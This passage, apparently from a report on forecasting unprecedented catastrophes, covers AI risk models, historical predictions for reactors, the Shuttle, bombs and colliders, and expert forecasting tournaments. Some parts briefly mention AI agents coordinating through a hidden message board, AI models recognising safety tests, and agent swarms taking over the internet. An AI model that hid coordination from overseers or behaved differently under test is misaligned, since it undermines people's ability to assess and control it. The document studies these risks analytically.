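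The models' simplifications also leave out routes to an accident within a scenario. Analysts can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the accident happens by an unlisted route. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which amounts to treating every unlisted route as impossible.

Another problem is that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model has an average chance of 50% of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But suppose the AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but the attack now succeeds about 30% of the time.

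SaferAI reduces this error by estimating every step for an AI model with a stated level of ability, but some error remains because two AI models with the same test score may differ in other ways. Modelling every dependence directly soon becomes impractical, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten form 45. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models were worth building while data were so poor, because detail can make guesses look more reliable than they are.

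Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happens, as insurers do with floods. For an irreversible AI failure, that would mean waiting for the harm the model is meant to help prevent. The workshop report suggests checking parts of the risk model instead. For example, a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers can test one of the estimates. Analysts can also vary each input to see which errors would change the conclusion, but a conclusion that doesn't change can still be wrong.

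SaferAI ran a small check by altering three of 12 probabilities before an expert reviewed them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer will notice some mistakes, but it comes from one expert in cybersecurity, where reviewers can draw on years of real attacks. Nobody could review the last steps of Carlsmith's argument in the same way, because there is no comparable record to draw on.

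Risk models also go out of date. SaferAI's process can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and developers may release a new AI model soon afterwards. If the estimates are linked to test scores, an analyst can use the new model's score to get an estimate without asking the experts again. But once AI models solve every task in a test, the score stops rising even if the danger continues to grow. The relationship between scores and risk may also change, for example when defenders start using AI to find flaws before attackers do. Workshop participants generally preferred to update risk models after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, rather than on a fixed timetable.

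### The case for writing the model down

Defenders of these methods accept most of this criticism. They reply that people who decide whether to release an AI model already rely on beliefs about how an accident might happen, and others can correct those beliefs only if they can see them. Two analysts who disagree about whether a risk is "significant" may argue indefinitely, but if each draws a fault tree, they may discover that they disagree only about whether the safeguards share a password, which somebody can check.

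Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical prediction can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cybercrime tenfold and the damage doesn't change, its makers have reason to look for the mistake. This argument is strong for cybercrime, which happens every day, but for an irreversible failure it applies only to the smaller events in the tree. That is one more reason to choose observable events.

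The workshop report recommends keeping a record of every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. Someone can then watch for signs that an assumption no longer holds, much as Rasmussen wanted plant operators to do. If OpenAI had kept such a record, the notes its agents left for one another in May might have contradicted a written assumption, giving staff a reason to recalculate the risk before restarting the tests.

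A model can also support a decision when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong. The workshop report suggests building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they lead to the same decision. In the database example, one analyst might think that 1% of safeguard failures have a common cause, and another 10%. They would estimate the chance of losing everything at about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, respectively. But both would find that a separate password for the backup makes the loss at least 50 times less likely, so the company can make that change without first settling who is right.

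## How predictions of unprecedented accidents fared in other technologies

Long before AI developers faced the problem, engineers and physicists had to predict accidents that had never happened. Experience with reactors, spacecraft, nuclear weapons and particle colliders has since tested some of their predictions. Four technologies are too few to estimate how often the method succeeds, but they show why particular predictions held or failed.

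### Core melts in nuclear reactors

The first estimates of the probability of a severe reactor accident relied on expert opinion. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a reactor that lost its cooling water, its emergency cooling and its containment could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

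The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used a model instead of a poll. Its director was the American engineer Norman Rasmussen, not the Rasmussen of the three strategies. His team built event trees and fault trees from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance staff make mistakes. Adding up the probabilities of the paths to a core melt gave about one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way.

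Reactors of the kind it studied had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year, which is some 300 times the predicted rate. Nearly all the confidence in the estimate therefore had to come from the model.

According to the summary, an accident among 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. An NRC history records that the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". The committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.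 EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, disagreed. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were more likely too pessimistic.

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. A misleading water-level reading convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

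The study had considered such leaks and rated small ones as more likely than the large pipe break that designers had mainly focused on. It had also included operator errors, but the chance that someone forgets to reopen a valve is much easier to estimate than the chance that a crew misunderstands the situation and turns down equipment that is working. STPA is better suited to finding the second kind of error.

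Whether the predicted frequency was right depends on which accidents and reactors an analyst counts. Fuel melted at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The reactor-years below are approximate.

| What the count includes | Reactor-years | Core melts expected at 1 in 20,000 | Core melts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial reactors since the study | 4,500 | 0.2 | 1 |
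| Power reactors worldwide to 2011, counting accidents | 14,500 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Power reactors worldwide to 2011, counting reactors | 14,500 | 0.7 | 5 |

The American record is consistent with the study, because the predicted rate gives a 20% chance of at least one core melt. Worldwide, the three accidents are about four times the expected number, just within the study's factor of five, but counting the five reactors separately gives about seven times the expected number, which is outside it.

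Defenders of the study can leave out Chernobyl because the study did not cover its Soviet design. They can also object to counting Fukushima three times, since one tsunami cut off the power to all three reactors. Critics can reply that a risk model should include such common causes, and that the study did cover the type of reactor used at Fukushima. They can also add earlier accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966. The study left Fermi 1 out of its clean record because that reactor was cooled with liquid sodium instead of water.

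By any of these counts, the estimate seems to have been too low by a factor of less than ten. That is fairly good for an accident that had never happened in this kind of reactor, and it supports the Lewis committee's view that the method was sounder than the stated confidence in its results.

### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the official report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly one in 100 and managers at one in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

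The managers' figure didn't come from a model of the Shuttle. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

A range safety officer had used the record of earlier rockets instead. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature designs, and that special care could bring it slightly below one in 100. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even a rate of one in 100 per booster would mean a booster failure on about one flight in 50.

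Feynman made his own estimate for the main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, with about 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess meant one failure per 500 engine-missions. NASA's own engineers had estimated one in 300, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000, and the managers again one in 100,000.

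NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, the second in 2003, when *Columbia* broke up on its return. The chance of at least two losses would be 39% at the engineers' rate of one in 100, and about one in a million at the managers' rate. Feynman gathered the engineers' figures after the first accident, so hindsight may have influenced some of them, but the one loss in the 110 later flights also fits their estimate.

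Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned since to recalculate the risk of the first flights, and got roughly one in ten. This is compatible with the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*, because by the rule of three the risk per flight could still have been as high as about 12%.

The managers had also misread their near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a depth of one third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring did not fail until it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion. He compared the rings to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a crack would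 show that the design had failed and had no safety margin.

NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, but analysts had obtained it by fitting a curve to data instead of working out how the gas damaged the rubber. Some measurements were twice the curve's value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. NASA reasoned in a similarly wishful way about the engines. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, NASA began counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, which meant that no engine had failed under the new definition.

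### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to fellow physicists in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theory division at Los Alamos, judged this very unlikely. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not rule out such a reaction when they tested the first bomb in July 1945.

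Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report a year later. Where they lacked data, they assumed values that increased the calculated danger. For example, they based the chance of nitrogen nuclei fusing on the nuclei's full physical size, and assumed that all the energy released stayed in the air at first. They still found that the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at temperatures above 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million.

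In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed. Those measurements are better evidence for the argument than the survival of the atmosphere, because a bomb with a 10% chance of igniting the air would still have left it intact nine times out of ten.

A famous risk estimate from this episode is unreliable. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that it was calculated to be slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 analysis that could have produced that figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was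 far too high.

### The wrong lesson from Castle Bravo

Los Alamos got another prediction badly wrong in Castle Bravo, its hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

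The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium that can both produce tritium, which fuels fusion, but the designers supposedly neglected the contribution of lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the safety of particle colliders, uses this story to ask whether a collider's safety argument could have a similar gap.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. When Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 made little difference to the yield, and a colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different software. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how readily it produces tritium rose more than sixfold within months of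 the test. But Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in how the original calculations treated materials under extreme pressure, and think the cause may never be fully understood. Their own detailed calculations are in an internal report, so outsiders would find them hard to check.

For 70 years, then, people may have drawn a lesson from the wrong cause, as Cotra nearly did with the breach of Hugging Face.

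The same laboratory made both the prediction that held and the one that failed. The designers of Castle Bravo needed an estimate close to the true yield, and an error of a factor of two was enough to put people in danger. The 1946 report only had to show that energy losses exceeded energy gains, so it could overstate the danger from the unknowns and still reach a safe answer. At the temperatures a bomb produces in air, its calculations could have been wrong by far more than a factor of two without changing that answer.

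### Safety arguments for particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

Physicists looked for natural collisions similar to those planned at RHIC. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause such collisions on the Moon, and the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years. A group led by Arnon Dar instead used the rate at which stars explode, since strangelets from cosmic rays would also destroy stars. The group put the chance of a disaster during RHIC's planned ten years of operation at less than two in 100 million.

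Kent multiplied these figures by the world's population of six billion. Dar's limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit from another group, led by Wit Busza, allowed 60,000. The first version of the group's paper called limits as weak as one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not ask the government to reconsider its permission.

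Dar's group also claimed its result showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But over 500 million years, a yearly risk of up to two in a billion adds up to about 1, so the limit allowed a high chance of destroying the Earth. Kent calculated that if society applied its policy on radiation hazards consistently, it would accept a yearly risk of no more than about one in 10¹⁵ (a million billion).

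The figures Kent criticised are upper limits on the risk. The Moon's survival gives the same limit even if strangelets cannot exist and the actual risk is zero. Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require stable strange matter to exist, strangelets to be able to carry a negative charge, and RHIC to be able to produce them. Kent accepts that physicists generally find the arguments against these conditions convincing, but he objects that the public reassurance relied on the numerical limits, which were too weak to justify it.

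One of the arguments also had a gap. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that it ignored observer selection, the fact that nobody would be left to notice if Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this using data on when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would make black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with a series of arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate but kept their electric charge, cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger to the Earth. They are unlikely to both survive and lose their charge. Even if they did, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth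 would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper, but Mangano spoke of less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Both colliders have run for years without harm, but that record would be about as likely if the risk were one in a million as if it were one in 10⁴⁰.

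### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability of one in 10⁴⁰ is far smaller than the chance that a physicist has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

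P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first term multiplies the chance that the argument is sound by the chance of a catastrophe if it is. The second term does the same for the case where the argument is flawed. A safety report gives only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe if it is. Then

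P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It would still be about one in a million if the report had given one in 10⁴⁰. Finding and correcting flaws can reduce the risk below that level, but more precise calculation cannot.

Allowing for the chance that an analysis is flawed changes its estimate less when the reported risk is larger. The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If the study had a 10% chance of being badly flawed, and the true rate in that case was one in 1,000, the combined rate would be about one in 7,000, roughly three times the study's figure. The Shuttle managers' estimate needed a larger correction. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of being right, and accepted the engineers' figure of one in 100 if it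 was wrong, should have put the risk at about one in 200.

Ord and colleagues base the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on retractions of scientific papers. One analysis estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, though physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

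They divide errors into three kinds. A calculation may contain a slip, as when a spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may omit something important, and their example is Castle Bravo, which they explain in the way Bates and Chadwick now reject. Or the underlying theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it. If each of the roughly 30 steps in Dar's argument had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

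When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake is more likely to have made the risk look too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. With a moderate estimate, the mistake could just as well have gone either way. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's figure at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

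The weakest point is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they see no good reason to be so confident. A physicist could reply that a mistake in an argument about white dwarfs doesn't make dangerous black holes likely, since several speculative things would still have to be true. This may well be right, but it is a second safety argument that somebody also has to check.

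A second safety argument can help a great deal. In the one-in-a-billion example, two independent arguments would both be flawed only once in a million, bringing the total risk down to about two in a billion. But safety arguments, like safeguards, can have common-cause failures. If the two arguments shared a tenth of their flaws, for example because both relied on the same theory, the risk would be about one in ten million.

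### What carries over to AI

The successful predictions relied on physical laws and data for which AI developers have no equivalent. Physicists could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, and cosmic rays had been causing collisions like those in the colliders for billions of years. Reactor analysts had failure rates for many of the parts. No known physical law limits what an AI agent can achieve with an internet connection, and there is no natural record of such agents to examine. A developer also can't copy the 1946 report's method of assuming the most dangerous plausible values, because doing so for a model's abilities, motives and skill at avoiding detection will usually lead to the conclusion that a disaster is possible.

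Firm limits can still support narrower claims. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot attack another company over the internet, however capable it is. But this limit holds only while nobody connects the computer or acts on what the agent writes.

The formula therefore matters even for moderate claims about AI. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then about one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model's predictions against smaller and more frequent accidents, having other people repeat the work, and having one team assess the risk while another argues that the danger is real. A developer can do all of this, but if both teams rely on the same tests and the AI model recognises them, the results will mislead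 both teams.

Feynman argued that the uneroded two thirds of the shuttle's O-ring was not a safety margin. For the same reason, the absence of damage when OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in May was not a safety margin.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in September 2026, argues that the wartime physicists' approach applies to any technology. They took a frightening hypothesis seriously and did the physics before deciding. The article calls for the same approach to AI, with evidence about what systems can do kept separate from speculation about how bad the outcome could be. It says extraordinary evidence is needed for the warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

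Investigating before deciding is good advice for any technology, but the wartime example doesn't support putting the burden of proof on the person who gives the warning. Teller had no extraordinary evidence that the air would burn, but his colleagues still looked for reasons it would not, and found strong ones. If AI developers followed their example, they would have to find comparably strong reasons why agents could not take over much of the internet.

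*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* disaster and defends acting on rougher evidence. It argues that the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, so they differed only in degree from people worried about AI. The difference is still large, because the range safety officer could count nearly 2,900 rocket flights. The paper also responds to the objection that people could use tiny probabilities of enormous harm to forbid almost anything, arguing that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities come mostly from expert opinion, as did Compton's three in a million and the Shuttle managers' one in 100,000.

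## Expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

When analysts have neither enough data nor a model they trust, they ask experts to estimate probabilities. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. The structure matters because, in an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior speaker can sway the others before they have worked out their own estimates.

### Asking in rounds

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds.

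The organisers first define the question precisely and train the experts on practice questions, where many people discover that their ranges are too narrow. Each expert then studies the evidence and answers alone, giving a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value. Next, the organisers show everyone the anonymous answers and the experts exchange reasons. One expert may know of an accident the others had never heard of, or two may find they understood the question differently. Finally, the experts revise their answers in private, without having to agree, and the organisers combine the results.

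How the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the average is about 12%, mostly because of the expert who said 50%.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give some experts more weight than others. He mixes in questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On ten such questions, the ranges of an expert who judges uncertainty well will contain about nine of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only four is almost certainly overconfident, because accurate 90% ranges would contain four or fewer in only about one of every 7,000 sets of ten questions.

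Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, but it also depends on where the true values fall within the ranges. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can include every true value by giving ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 such studies, holding back some of the known answers as a test. The panel weighted by these scores did better than an equally weighted one in 26 of the studies.

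Testing experts on questions with known answers is useful only if those questions resemble the one they are trying to forecast. Volcanologists can answer questions about past eruptions before estimating the next one. There are no past AI takeovers to test experts on, and accuracy in forecasting AI test scores doesn't show that an expert can forecast a takeover.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

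The largest attempt to apply such methods to human extinction took place from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, recruited 169 people. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The other 80 were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

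Rose Hadshar, in a post she wrote with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters. Next they moved to teams that mixed the two groups, and finally they read another team's arguments and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* describes the hope that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions.

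The forecasters disagreed about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives their forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Group | Lowest quarter of forecasts is below | Median | Highest quarter is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

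The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, and forecasts within each group vary by more than that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had money to gain from sharing their best arguments.

They suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

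That explanation may be right, but reasonable people can also fail to agree. Two analysts with different priors can still disagree widely after seeing the same million failure-free runs of a model, and the tournament offered much less evidence than that. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The project, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI, so further argument about AI would not have settled them.

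### The first questions with answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
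| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But the outcomes had a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

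The specialists did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median specialist expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports asking a group. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule like that is accurate about a rare disaster only until the first one occurs.

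The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. It found no correlation between how accurately people forecast the 38 short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The experts put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

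The panel seems to be repeating the earlier mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent test results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a reason for experts to raise their risk estimates if those are low because they expect slow progress, but not if they are low because they expect very capable AI to be easy to control.

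### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent events a 0.1% chance, and a critic says the true figure is 1%. To find out who is right, they have to wait and count how many of the events happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives each event a 0.1% chance of happening and a critic gives it 1%. With 38 events, probably none will happen. The chance of that is 96% if the forecaster is right and 68% if the critic is, so the count would be weak evidence for either figure. With 630 events, the forecaster expects 0.63 to happen and the critic expects 6.3. They could agree to accept the critic's figure if three or more happen, and the forecaster's otherwise. This rule would give the wrong answer about 3% of the time if the forecaster is right and about 5% if the critic is. So it takes around 630 resolved forecasts to separate the two figures with reasonable confidence. Separating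 0.01% from 0.1% in the same way would take about 6,300.

Ordinary scoring is much less sensitive, because it mixes rare events with common ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. When an everyday event does happen, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The second gap is about 700 times the first, so a forecaster who exaggerates every small risk tenfold can still win easily.

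Narayanan and Kapoor consider an extreme case in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to have a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would need about a hundred million.

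A test consisting only of rare events could detect this kind of exaggeration with a few hundred events, so the claim that it is "empirically undetectable" is too strong. But the test would have to use events such as bank failures and earthquakes, and someone who judges those well may still be wrong about AI by a factor of ten.

### What people mean by a small number

Many people write 1% when they mean "very unlikely", without considering whether they mean one in 100 or one in 100,000. In a survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk fell by several orders of magnitude when it asked for odds ("one in how many?") and listed some familiar rare events for comparison, so the estimates can't have reflected firm beliefs.

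Scoring rules may add to the problem. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that anyone unsure of a tiny probability therefore has reason to report the higher end of their range.

A forecaster's estimate can also be high because he allows for a mistake in his reasoning, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. If he believes the risk is one in a million but sees a 10% chance that he has misunderstood the problem and the risk is really 5%, he will report about 0.5%. A reader can't tell from that number alone that he would put the risk at either 5% or almost nothing if he knew whether he had misunderstood the problem.

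The definition of the event can make an even larger difference. In June 2026 researchers at MIT published a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The institute's panel gave 0.3% for the same period. The two results are compatible because the MIT study counted losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy or democracy, as a catastrophe, whereas the panel's question was about some 800 million deaths.

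Forecasters also have to guess what other people will do. A forecaster may put the risk at 1% because he expects governments to intervene, but would put it at 10% if he knew they wouldn't. If governments took the 1% as a reason to do nothing, the risk by his own estimate would be 10%. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one assuming intervention and one assuming none.

### Who counts as an expert

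Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and another quarter were 25% or higher. In the tournament, the median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. An organiser can therefore change the result more than twentyfold by choosing whom to invite, though the survey's question was also somewhat broader.

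Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these groups lean towards worry. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and those who specialise in AI safety work among people who share their fears. Many forecasters also belong to circles that were already concerned about extinction.

This argument is a reason to discount high estimates, but selection can also bias estimates downward. Employees of AI companies have money and careers at stake in the technology, and generalists may give low figures because they haven't followed the subject closely. Narayanan and Kapoor would give superforecasters more weight than specialists because earlier research had found superforecasters more accurate. The tournament's results, which came out after they wrote, don't support that preference. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the specialists were more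 accurate on AI.

### Forecasts that nobody will be left to score

Tetlock's usual remedy for vague predictions is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. A forecaster who says that extinction is unlikely can be proved right in 2100, but if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

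Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers put the same question to separate groups and reward each participant for predicting what another group will say. If the others are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answer should be to work out the true one. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. The tournament used it for its long-range questions.

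The method depends on evidence that leads careful people to the same answer. Without such evidence, forecasters may do better by guessing each other's opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give everyone an obvious number to aim at. Forecasts in a second tournament might converge around 3% and 0.38% even if nobody had learned anything.

Another approach is to look for earlier events that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions about such events.

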